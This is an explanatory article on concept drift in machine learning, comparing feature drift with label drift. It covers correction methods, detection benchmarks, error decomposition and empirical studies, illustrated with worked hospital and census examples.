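The test result is the feature here, so both P(x) and P(y|x) have changed. The share of wrong results has stayed the same, because the test is equally accurate for sick and healthy people. But suppose a doctor treats patients whose chance of disease exceeds 60%. If the doctor still believes that a positive result means a 50% chance of disease, the 34% of people who test positive won't get the treatment they now should.

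The correction multiplies the old probability of each label by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one:

P(y|x) × Q(y)/P(y)

and then divides the results by their total, so that they add up to 1. It follows from Bayes' rule. The new probability Q(y|x) is P(x|y) Q(y)/Q(x), and P(x|y) is P(y|x) P(x)/P(y). Substituting one into the other gives the product above times P(x)/Q(x), which is the same for every label and so disappears in the division.

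After a positive result, the old model gives 0.5 for disease and 0.5 for no disease. The ratios are 0.3/0.1 = 3 for disease and 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78 for no disease. Multiplying each probability by its ratio gives 1.5 and 0.39, which sum to 1.89, so the corrected chance of disease is 1.5/1.89 ≈ 79%.

With two labels, the correction requires only the new prevalence, even if the model has thousands of features. We can calculate it from the test results without any new diagnoses. If the prevalence is π, the share of positive results is 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π), and setting this equal to 34% gives π = 30%. Label drift without such a structure requires new labels wherever P(y|x) has changed.

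The correction assumes that P(x|y) has stayed fixed, meaning here that the sensitivity and specificity are the same as before. That might be false if, for example, the disease has spread in a milder form that is harder to detect. Suppose the prevalence is 30% but the sensitivity has fallen to 70%. Then 12.5% of people with a negative result have the disease, but the corrected model estimates 4.5%.

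The doctors could not detect the problem from the test results alone. The share of positives would be 28%, the same as if the prevalence were 22.5% and the sensitivity were still 90%. The doctors would have to diagnose some patients by other means to notice the difference.

The correction also requires every label to have appeared in the training data. Webb and colleagues describe a business that predicts which option visitors to a web page will choose, and then adds a new option. The old model gives the new option a probability of zero, which stays zero when the correction multiplies it by a ratio.

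### When the best model changes

Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022), in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss*, asked when drift makes a new model necessary. They say model drift has occurred if no single model in the class comes close to the lowest possible loss both before and after the change. A weaker definition requires only that at least one of the best models before the change is no longer among the best after it. The weaker definition matters when several models tie for best before the drift and only some of them remain good, because whether retraining is needed then depends on which model is in use.

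Their main theorem covers models that give the probability of a yes-or-no label, with squared error as the loss. If the model class can approximate any continuous function, model drift occurs if and only if P(y|x) changes. Under these conditions, the common view of feature drift is right that it never makes a new model necessary, whereas label drift always does.

Whether drift does harm depends partly on the loss. With classification error, the label drift from 0.9 to 0.7 leaves the best decision unchanged. The harm also depends on how flexible the model is, as Hinder and colleagues show with a linear classifier. In their example, the label is positive when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, both before and after the drift, so this is a pure feature drift. Before the drift, x₁ is always negative, so the label is positive exactly when x₂ is negative. Afterwards, x₁ is always positive, so the label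 is positive exactly when x₂ is positive. A linear classifier can be perfect in either period, but the one from the first period gets every case in the second period wrong, which is as bad as any label drift could be.

Label drift can also add error that refitting the same kind of model cannot remove. Suppose x is uniform between 0 and 1 and the label changes from x − 1/6 to x². This is pure label drift, and it changes the label at almost every x. The line x − 1/6, which fit the old label exactly, is also the best straight-line fit to x², so refitting a line would change nothing. The new mean squared error of 1/180 is entirely class gap.

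Hinder and colleagues conclude that after a pure feature drift, one can keep the old training data when using decision trees or nearest-neighbour methods, but may have to discard that data when using linear regression or support vector machines (classifiers that are linear in their basic form). A tree fitted before the drift may still predict poorly after it. In the example with two features, the old training data contain no positive values of x₁, so the tree would also fail at first. The theorem implies only that one tree can be right in both periods, and fitting that tree still requires labels from the second period.

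They tested these ideas on eight synthetic datasets and three real ones. They shuffled the real data to remove any unknown drift, then added label drift by switching labels and feature drift by dividing the feature space into regions. Both kinds of drift significantly lowered the accuracy of all eight learning methods on nearly every dataset. The only inconclusive results were for two linear methods on one dataset with feature drift.

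In a further test, Hinder and colleagues trained models on old and new cases together. After label drift, these models did worse than models trained and tested without any drift, but after feature drift the difference was mostly inconclusive. Decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods gained the most from the added cases, while two linear methods and naive Bayes gained nothing.

### Simulated streams with one kind of drift

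Webb and colleagues tested how quickly methods recover from each pure drift. Their simulated cases had five features with three possible values each, for 243 combinations. They gave every combination one of three labels at random, with no noise, so a perfect model would make no mistakes. They generated 100 streams of 300,000 cases each, with an abrupt drift after case 100,000, and ran 13 learners that kept learning from labelled cases after the drift.

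To create pure label drift, Webb and colleagues gave new labels to a chosen share of the 243 combinations. Every learner's error rose immediately, and it rose more when the drift was larger. This is expected, because a model that was perfect before the drift and then stopped learning would, on average, be wrong in that same share of cases.

Recovery time was less predictable. Naive Bayes and one other learner took longer to recover from larger drifts. Four learners, three of them decision trees, took equally long whatever the size. For the other seven, recovery time varied, but not consistently with the size of the drift. One of these seven, which used a drift detector called EDDM, recovered much faster when all the labels changed than when half or three quarters did. The paper doesn't explain this, but a complete change probably makes the detector discard the old model sooner.

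For pure feature drift, Webb and colleagues changed how common the feature values were and kept all the labels. The tree learners' error jumped even though the ideal decision tree was the same before and after the drift, and again the jump was larger for larger drifts. For eight of the 13 learners, however, a larger drift also tended to lead to a lower error in the end.

Webb and colleagues attribute both effects to rare combinations. They drew the frequencies of the feature values at random, which made some combinations much more common than others. On average, the most common one accounts for about 8.5% of the cases and the rarest for fewer than two in 100,000. The trees had therefore not learned the labels of some combinations when the drift occurred. When a drift makes such a combination common, the tree's mistakes on it add more to its error rate, but the tree also gets enough cases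 to learn from. It has probably already learned the labels of combinations that were common before the drift and are now rare.

They then followed one type of tree for a million cases after the drift, in 1,000 pairs of streams. Each pair had one stream with a large feature drift and one without drift. At the end, the tree's error was lower on the stream with drift in 126 pairs, lower on the stream without drift in 75, and equal in the rest.

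Four learners never returned to the error they would have had without the feature drift. Three of them used naive Bayes, which estimates the distribution of the features within each class, and feature drift changes that distribution. The fourth was a tree-based method, which surprised Webb and colleagues.

They call these results preliminary. Because the labels contain no noise, every change in P(y|x) reverses the right answer, so the simulation doesn't include harmless changes like the one from 0.9 to 0.7. The learners also got new labels throughout. Without them, the error would have stayed high after a feature drift.

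### Treating the two drifts differently

Label drift, unlike pure feature drift, makes some of what a model correctly learned untrue, and this can interfere with its predictions. Oliveira and colleagues saw this in the cluster-based classifier IGMM-CD, where one old cluster remained in an area that now belonged to the other class.

They therefore designed a classifier with two ways of adapting. For small changes, it shifts the nearest cluster slightly towards each new case, and adds a cluster if the case is far from all clusters of its class. If its error rises sharply, a drift detector makes it start again from recent cases. While it collects them, it uses whichever of up to 20 stored models predicts the newest cases best.

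The detector responds to the size of the error and can't identify which distribution has changed. Oliveira and colleagues expected a severe label drift to trigger it, but thought a feature drift or a mild label drift usually would not. This fits Webb and colleagues' suggestion to refine the old model after a small abrupt drift and start afresh after a large one.

Oliveira and colleagues tested what each part contributed by switching the parts off one at a time on seven synthetic streams. The gradual adjustments significantly improved accuracy on four streams, with the largest gains on those with pure feature drift, as intended. But starting again helped on all seven, and its largest gain was also on a stream with only feature drift. Their explanation is that relearning a simple problem from scratch can be faster than adjusting an old model piece by piece, even if most of the old model is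 still correct.

On all 14 streams, seven of them real, the new classifier was significantly more accurate than three earlier ones that also treat the two drifts separately. Adaptive random forests, which don't distinguish between the drifts, had a better average rank for accuracy than the new classifier (2.48 compared with 3.42), but the difference was not significant. Knowing the kind of drift may still help in choosing a response, but these results give little reason to think it matters more than the choice of learning method.

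### Label drift taken from real data

Researchers who simulate label drift choose how drastic it is. In two of the streams that Oliveira and colleagues used, each drift changed the correct class in almost 90% of the feature space. *Real vs. Virtual Drift* (Hinder, Brinkrolf and colleagues, 2026) proposed a way to take both kinds of drift from real data instead.

Suppose a stream contains one batch of cases from January and another from July. We fit a model, such as a random forest, to each batch to estimate its P(y|x), then use both models to draw new labels for each batch. Compared with the original January data, January's cases with labels from the July model show pure label drift, July's cases with labels from the January model show pure feature drift, and July's cases with July's labels show full concept drift.

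They applied this approach to five real data sources, including electricity prices and weather records, and compared the results with those from five synthetic streams. They trained five types of model on 400 cases and tested them on 200 cases with no drift, 200 with label drift and 200 with feature drift. They repeated this 500 times and counted how often each type of drift made the predictions worse.

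On the synthetic streams, feature drift and label drift both usually did harm, and label drift did so more often. The effects were much weaker on the real data. Hinder and colleagues had strengthened the label drift there by flipping some labels, but feature drift still did slightly more harm than label drift for every type of model except support vector machines. In two of the five sources, the natural label drift was too weak to use.

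They conclude that the belief that feature drift matters less "does not hold up", which is too general a conclusion to draw from five data sources. The experiment counts how often performance fell, so a rare but disastrous label drift would barely affect the result. With only 400 training cases, the data covers many feature values sparsely, which makes feature drift more harmful. Where July's cases are unlike any in January, the January model extrapolates their labels, which may be unrealistic. Still, the results suggest that simulations have exaggerated the typical amount of label drift.

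The same paper tested whether outdated cases are worth keeping. It added 200 cases from before or after a drift to 400 cases from the distribution the model would be used on. On the synthetic streams, adding cases with label drift usually made the model worse. On the real data without artificial flips, the added cases helped more often than they hurt, even when their labels came from a different P(y|x).

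Wrong labels can sometimes improve an estimate. Suppose a hospital has 400 new records of one type of patient, 70% of whom now stay longer than a week, and 200 old records from when the share was 72%. An estimate from the new records alone has an expected squared error of about 0.00053. Adding the old records biases the estimate by 0.7 percentage points but reduces random variation enough to lower the expected squared error to 0.00039. If the old share had been 90%, adding the old records would have raised the error to 0.0047. The old records stop being useful when the share has changed by about four percentage points, and this limit would be lower with more new records.

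## Finding out which drift occurred and what it cost

To decide whether its old records are still useful, the hospital needs to know how much P(y|x) has changed. New feature values arrive with every patient, but the labels come later, and in some applications never. The Cloudera Fast Forward Labs report *Inferring Concept Drift Without Labeled Data* (2021) gives card fraud and lending as examples. Customers may take months to report a fraudulent payment, and a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

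### What unlabelled data can show

Analysts can detect feature drift from feature values alone. The simplest method uses a statistical test to compare each feature's old and new values. Testing 100 features at the usual 5% level would produce about five false alarms even without drift, so analysts require stronger evidence from each test. Separate tests also miss changes in how features vary together, as in the earlier example of two features that were always equal in training and independent afterwards. A classifier trained to tell old cases from new ones can detect this kind of change. If it does better than chance on held-out cases, P(x) has changed.

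Pure label drift does not change the distribution of the features. If faster treatment shortens emergency patients' stays but the mix of patients doesn't change, the new feature values have the same distribution they would have had without the faster treatment. A detector that uses only features is therefore equally likely to raise an alarm whether or not the drift has happened. The problem remains when P(x) changes too, because unlabelled cases provide information only about Q(x), which is compatible with any Q(y|x).

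In practice, people often monitor P(x) and hope that P(y|x) changes at the same time. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs point out that this leads to two kinds of mistake. It misses changes in P(y|x) that don't show in the features, as when a clothing shop's customer moves from the tropics to Alaska and the shop goes on offering the same clothes. It also raises alarms about changes in P(x) that don't affect P(y|x). (The report's claim that a change in P(y|x) always lowers performance is wrong, since label drift can also lower the error.)

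Needless alarms become more common as the amount of data grows. With a million patients in each period, a rise in emergencies from 20% to 20.5% of patients is almost nine standard errors, so any test would detect it. But the error rate of the hospital's rule would rise only from 10% to 10.125%.

Monitoring the distribution of the model's predictions instead of the features can reduce such alarms, because changes in features that the model ignores don't affect its predictions. But a fixed model's predictions depend only on the features, so they can't reveal pure label drift either.

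An analyst can learn more from unlabelled data by making an assumption about the drift. Under label shift, for example, the analyst can calculate the new prevalence of a disease from the share of positive test results, provided that the test's sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

### Testing for label drift with labels

Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, treat the time T at which a case arrives as one more random variable. There is no drift if T is independent of the data. Feature drift means that x depends on T. A change in P(y|x) means that y depends on T even among cases with the same x. (The survey prints "independence" in this last definition, evidently by mistake.)

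The condition "with the same x" matters. When emergencies rose from 20% to 80% of the hospital's admissions, the share of all patients who stayed longer than a week rose from 18% to 57%. The label depended on time overall but not within each type of admission, so this was a pure feature drift.

To test for label drift, the hospital can compare the share of long stays among emergency patients before and after the suspected change. If the share falls from 70% to 40%, 100 labelled patients from each period are more than enough, because the expected difference is about 4.5 standard errors. If it falls only to 65%, the hospital would need about 700 from each period for the expected difference to reach two standard errors.

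With many features, few cases share exactly the same x, so analysts usually compare fitted models instead. If the models have the wrong form, feature drift alone can change their coefficients, as it changed the slope of the line fitted to y = x² from 0.8 to 1.2. An analyst could mistake this change for label drift, and more data would make the mistaken conclusion look more certain.

One remedy is to reweight the cases before fitting so that both periods have the same feature distribution. The old density was 2(1 − x) and the new one 2x. If each old case gets a weight of x and each new case a weight of 1 − x, both weighted samples have the density 6x(1 − x), and both fits give the line x − 0.2. After reweighting, any difference between the lines that sampling error can't explain must come from a change in P(y|x).

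### Feature monitors and error monitors

Systems that receive labels usually track the model's error rate and raise an alarm when it increases. The next table compares this with monitoring the features. As before, the hospital starts with 20% emergencies and an error rate of 10%.

| What changes | Feature monitor | New error of the old rule | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies rise to 80% of patients | Alarm | 25% | 25% |
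| Long stays among emergencies fall to 40% | No alarm | 16% | 12% |
| Emergencies fall to 9% of patients, and long stays among them to 40% | Alarm | 10% | 8% |
| Long stays rise to 10% of planned admissions and 90% of emergencies | No alarm | 10% | 10% |

An error monitor would raise an alarm in the first two cases, but a new rule would make better decisions in the second and third. In the last case neither monitor raises an alarm, and the rule's decisions are still the best possible. However, its probabilities of 5% and 70% are now wrong, which matters to anyone who relies on them. A monitor that tracked the squared error of the probabilities could detect this, because that error rises from 0.080 to 0.100.

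Hinder and colleagues call the connection between a model's loss, the need to adapt the model and a change in P(y|x) "rather vague", because it depends heavily on the model class. They accept the loss as a reasonable signal for updating a model. But they recommend monitoring the data distribution itself for people who want to know whether the world has changed, such as engineers watching a water network or a production line.

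Error monitors also need a baseline. Hornung and colleagues found that cross-validation often underestimates the error if the data were already drifting during training. The first alarm may then be due to a baseline that was too low rather than to new drift.

### A benchmark of fourteen detectors

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets. It shuffled each dataset to remove any existing drift, then introduced one artificial drift at a random point in the second half, and repeated this 50 times for each type of drift. A decision tree kept learning throughout. The paper ranked the detectors from 1 (best) to 14 (worst) by F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of drifts detected.

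The benchmark used four types of drift:

- Label swap gives every case of one class the label of another. The features stay the same, so this is pure label drift.
- Feature filtering removes every case in which a chosen feature exceeds its median, which is pure feature drift.
- Feature permutation rearranges the columns, so that a value which used to be a temperature may now be a pressure. Both P(x) and P(y|x) change.
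- The class prior drift removes some cases of one class at random, which is label shift.

One algorithm, ABCD, took part in two versions. One monitored the features and the other monitored the tree's errors, so comparing them shows what difference the input makes. SEED and ADWIN also monitor errors. Their average ranks for abrupt drifts were:

| Type of drift | ABCD on features | ABCD on errors | SEED | ADWIN |
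|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label swap | 13.1 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Feature filtering | 12.7 | 8.1 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Feature permutation | 1.0 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| Class prior | 13.1 | 8.0 | 3.9 | 4.1 |

The feature monitor was the best of all 14 detectors on every dataset when the feature columns were permuted, and close to the worst when labels were swapped. The second result was inevitable because swapping labels leaves the features unchanged. But the monitor also ranked poorly on feature filtering, which does change them. The paper's claim that detectors without labels do better on feature drift therefore holds for this detector only under permutation. Filtering may be hard to detect because it removes cases without adding unfamiliar ones. Label shift usually changes P(x) too, but here the change was apparently too weak or too slow to detect.

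These ranks don't measure whether an alarm was useful, because the benchmark counts an alarm as correct if the distribution changed, even if the model's predictions got no worse. The benchmark also gives the error monitors each label immediately after the prediction, which few real systems can do. The paper acknowledges this, and also that shuffling removed the seasons and trends of the original data. Most detectors were worse at detecting gradual drifts than abrupt ones, and real drifts are often gradual.

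### Detecting label drift with few labels

Labelling everything is usually too expensive. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs quote an estimate for detecting hate speech on Twitter, which then received about 500 million tweets a day. Labelling 0.5% of each day's tweets would have cost $50,000 and taken 350 people twelve hours.

Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Retrain?*, looked for a cheaper way to detect drift for the telecoms company Ericsson. They found that existing detectors designed to work with few labels still needed labels for 5% of cases on average, and sometimes for all of them. These detectors also chose cases for labelling one at a time, so experts could not plan their work.

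The CDSeer method divides the most recent cases into clusters, and experts label a sample from them, at most about 1% of the cases. CDSeer spreads those labels to similar cases and trains a second model, the inspector, on the result. It then tracks how often the inspector's predictions for new cases differ from the deployed model's, and raises an alarm if that rate rises. Because both models get the same x, a real difference between their predictions is evidence about P(y|x) and doesn't require a change in P(x).

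On a private Ericsson dataset, Pham and colleagues report 57% better precision than the best existing method of this kind, with 99% fewer labels. Nobody outside the company can check that result. The method would probably miss a fall in a label's probability from 90% to 70%, because two classifiers disagree only when their decisions differ. And if the inspector learned badly from its few labels, its errors may cause the disagreement, rather than drift.

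### Splitting a change in error

Once labels from both periods are available, the hospital can ask how much of a change in error came from changes in P(x) and how much from changes in P(y|x). Suppose half of its patients belong to group A and half to group B, and a model's error is 5% in group A and 30% in group B. Later, 80% of patients belong to group A, and the error is 15% in group A and still 30% in group B.

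The total error was 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%, and it is now 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 30% = 18%. It barely changed because the easier group grew from 50% to 80% of the data, which nearly offset the rise in that group's error from 5% to 15%.

To separate the two effects, the hospital can change one distribution at a time. With the new mix and the old error rates, the total would have been 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. With the old mix and the new error rates, it would have been 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 30% = 22.5%. The two possible orders give different answers:

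| Order | Part from P(x) | Part from P(y\|x) | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix first, then error rates | −7.5 points | +8 points | +0.5 points |
| Error rates first, then mix | −4.5 points | +5 points | +0.5 points |

The results differ because the group whose error rose also became more common. Its share rose by 0.3 and its error by 10 points, and the product of the two, 3 points, is counted toward whichever distribution changes second. Neither order is more correct, since they measure the effect of label drift on different patients. Label drift adds 8 points of error for today's patients and would have added 5 for the old ones.

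Monitoring the overall error rate would be nearly useless here, because detecting a rise from 17.5% to 18% at two standard errors requires about 47,000 labelled patients from each period. The rise from 5% to 15% in group A can be detected at the same threshold with about 70 group A patients from each period.

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) handles the problem of order with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The method averages each distribution's contribution over all possible orders. In the hospital, P(x) gets −6 points and P(y|x) gets +6.5. The analyst can also split the joint distribution into more than two parts, for example to separate a drift in patients' ages from a drift in their test results. The number of combinations doubles with each added part, so ten parts require 1,024. Averaging gives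 a single answer, but it is a convention for dividing the 3 points, and the data give no reason to prefer it to other conventions.

### Cases that occur in only one period

Either order can fail when some feature values occur in only one period. Changing the mix first requires an old error rate for every kind of patient in the new period, and there is none for kinds the hospital hadn't seen before. Changing the error rates first has the same problem with kinds of patient who no longer come.

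Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore compare error rates only over feature values that are reasonably common in both periods. They define a shared feature distribution

S(x) ∝ P(x) Q(x) / (P(x) + Q(x))

which is high where both densities are high and zero where either is zero. Write r_P(x) and r_Q(x) for the model's average loss at x before and after the drift. The change in risk is then the sum of three terms:

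1. E_S[r_P(x)] − E_P[r_P(x)], the effect of moving from the old features to the shared ones, with P(y|x) as it was before.
2. E_S[r_Q(x) − r_P(x)], the effect of the change in P(y|x) on the shared features.
3. E_Q[r_Q(x)] − E_S[r_Q(x)], the effect of moving from the shared features to the new ones, with P(y|x) as it is now.

For the hospital, S puts about 68% of the weight on group A and 32% on group B. The three terms are −4.6, +6.8 and −1.8 points, which add up to the total rise of half a point, apart from rounding error. The label term, +6.8, lies between the 5 and 8 points from the two simple orders.

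Now suppose that the error rates of groups A and B stay at 5% and 30%, but a fifth of patients belong to a new group C, for which the model is wrong half the time. A and B share the rest equally. The total error rises from 17.5% to 24%, and all 6.5 points go into the third term because S gives group C no weight. Cai and colleagues count this as an effect of the change in P(x). That is sensible, since there are no earlier group C patients to show whether P(y|x) changed for that group.

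The method needs only enough new labels to measure the model's error, which may be far fewer than training a new model would take. Cai and colleagues find the weights by training a classifier to distinguish old cases from new ones. If there are equally many of each, an old case's weight is proportional to the classifier's probability that it is new, and a new case's weight is proportional to the probability that it is old. These are the same weights that gave the two straight lines equal slopes. Before rescaling, they can't exceed 1, so they avoid the very large values that make density ratios unstable.

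The choice of S is somewhat arbitrary. Making S proportional to the smaller of the two densities would change the hospital's label part from 6.8 to 7.1 points. Cai and colleagues tried alternatives and found that their conclusions hardly changed.

### From diagnosis to remedy

Cai and colleagues tested the method on American census data, using models that predict whether a person has a job. They created each drift themselves, so they knew what the method should find.

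In the first test, a model was trained in West Virginia without education as a feature, then used in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%, and the method attributed much of the drop to a change in P(y|x), which is the effect of an unrecorded feature. Adding education to the West Virginia data and refitting the model brought its accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

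In the second test, the training data contained only people aged 25 or under, while the new cases included all ages. The third term accounted for most of the loss, which suggests a need for data on the kinds of people who were rare or absent in the training data. Training on more people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data included all ages but too many young people, the first term became larger, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

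But a large first term doesn't always mean that reweighting will help. The split shows only which distribution raised the current model's error, not whether another model would do better. The hospital's rise in error from 10% to 25% came entirely from the change in P(x), and all of it was noise, so reweighting wouldn't have reduced it.

Cai and colleagues also used the method to find out why a popular technique for feature drift had failed on satellite pictures. The technique trains a neural network to compress pictures so that old and new ones look alike in compressed form. This reduced the loss from drift in the compressed features, but the loss from changes in P(y|x), where x is now the compressed features, grew. Accuracy on the new pictures was no better than with ordinary training.

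### What drifts between places and years

How often does each kind of drift cause large losses in real data? Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, looked at this in 2023 with five tabular datasets on American incomes, house moves, health insurance, road accidents and taxi rides. They trained models in one place or year and tested them in another, then applied the method of Cai and colleagues to 169 pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 87% of these pairs, more than half of the loss came from P(y|x). (The paper's introduction gives 80%, without explaining the difference.)

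They studied seven pairs in more detail, including one with an artificial feature drift that they created by changing the mix of ages. They also compared 22 learning methods, each with 200 settings, and used R² to measure how well accuracy on the old data predicted accuracy on the new data. An R² of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means none.

| Task and change | Fall in accuracy | Share from P(y\|x) | R² between old and new accuracy |
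|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.19 |
| House moves, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% | 0.37 |
| Health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% | 0.04 |
| Health insurance in New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% | 0.75 |
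| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people (artificial) | 11.2 points | 0% | 0.84 |

The models that were best on the old data tended to remain the best when feature drift dominated, as in the ImageNet comparison, but the old ranking predicted the new one poorly when label drift dominated. So a team that chooses a model by its accuracy on the team's own data may choose badly if P(y|x) is different where the model will be used.

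The 87% doesn't mean that label drift causes most of the damage everywhere. Liu and colleagues counted only pairs with large losses, many pairs share the same states, and the result is for one type of model, XGBoost, which is an ensemble of decision trees. They expect label drift to be rarer in images and text, where the input usually contains most of what determines the label.

Most of their comparisons were also between places, which differ in laws, wages and languages, and census tables don't record most of these differences. Feature drift dominated in only one natural change in the table, and that change was between years. This may explain why *Real vs. Virtual Drift*, which took its drifts from data that changed over time, found feature drift slightly more harmful than label drift for most models.

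The results for Puerto Rico support this explanation. Liu and colleagues fitted one model to Californian data and one to Puerto Rican data, after weighting both to the shared feature distribution, and looked for people for whom the two models' predictions differed. These were mainly college-educated people in jobs such as management, finance, law and teaching. Such jobs depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish. Adding each person's English proficiency to the data cut the accuracy loss from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same feature made no significant difference when the model moved from California to South Dakota.

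Knowing where the models disagreed also helped with collecting labels. For five learning methods, adding 250 Puerto Rican cases from the affected group improved accuracy more than adding 250 random ones.

These results held up when *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, the August 2025 version of Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), extended the project to eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Changes in P(y|x) were still the most common. Methods designed to be robust to drift did no better than ordinary ones, and model class and settings mattered more than the details of the robust method. The larger study comes from the same group, so it is not an independent replication.

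In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis and colleagues (2017) fitted seven kinds of model to 2003 admissions to American veterans' hospitals and tested them on the following nine years. The models kept ranking patients about as well as before, but they increasingly overestimated the risk of kidney injury. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed this. The overestimates grew less in the random forest and the neural network than in the regression models. The size of the effect may differ in current models, since these were older models trained on older data.

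### Can feature drift predict the size of label drift?

Unlabelled data can't reveal P(y|x) without further assumptions, but feature drift might still roughly indicate how far P(y|x) has moved. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) tested this on two large projects in which laboratories around the world repeated the same psychology experiments. The data cover 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. The features were participants' characteristics, such as age, gender, education and political views.

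For each pair of sites, Jin and colleagues used the full results from one site and only the features from the other to predict the effect that the second site would find, along with a range that should contain the second site's estimate with a stated probability. The ranges contained the estimate too rarely when the calculation assumed no drift, and still too rarely when it corrected for feature drift but assumed that P(y|x) was the same at both sites. So P(y|x) differed between sites, even though the laboratories had tried to run identical experiments. The paper cites a similar result from welfare-to-work programmes, where differences in participants' recorded characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

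But on a common standardised scale, the change in P(y|x) was often smaller than the change in P(x). They used this pattern to widen the ranges according to how much the features differed. The new ranges contained the estimates about as often as they should, and were much narrower than ranges that allow for the worst possible change in P(y|x).

Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which sites differ because of many small, random influences that favour no particular direction. Such influences would disturb P(x) and P(y|x) to a similar degree, so the observed change in P(x) indicates how large the unobserved change in P(y|x) might be. It doesn't indicate whether effects will be stronger or weaker, so it helps to state the uncertainty of a prediction but can't correct the prediction itself.

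The explanation wouldn't apply to the hospital's faster treatment, which is one large change with a definite direction and no effect on who arrives. Jin and colleagues warn similarly about studies that change how they recruit people, for example from university students to the middle-aged. They studied the average effects of experiments, so the bound would need to be tested on the errors of a prediction model before anyone could assume it holds there.
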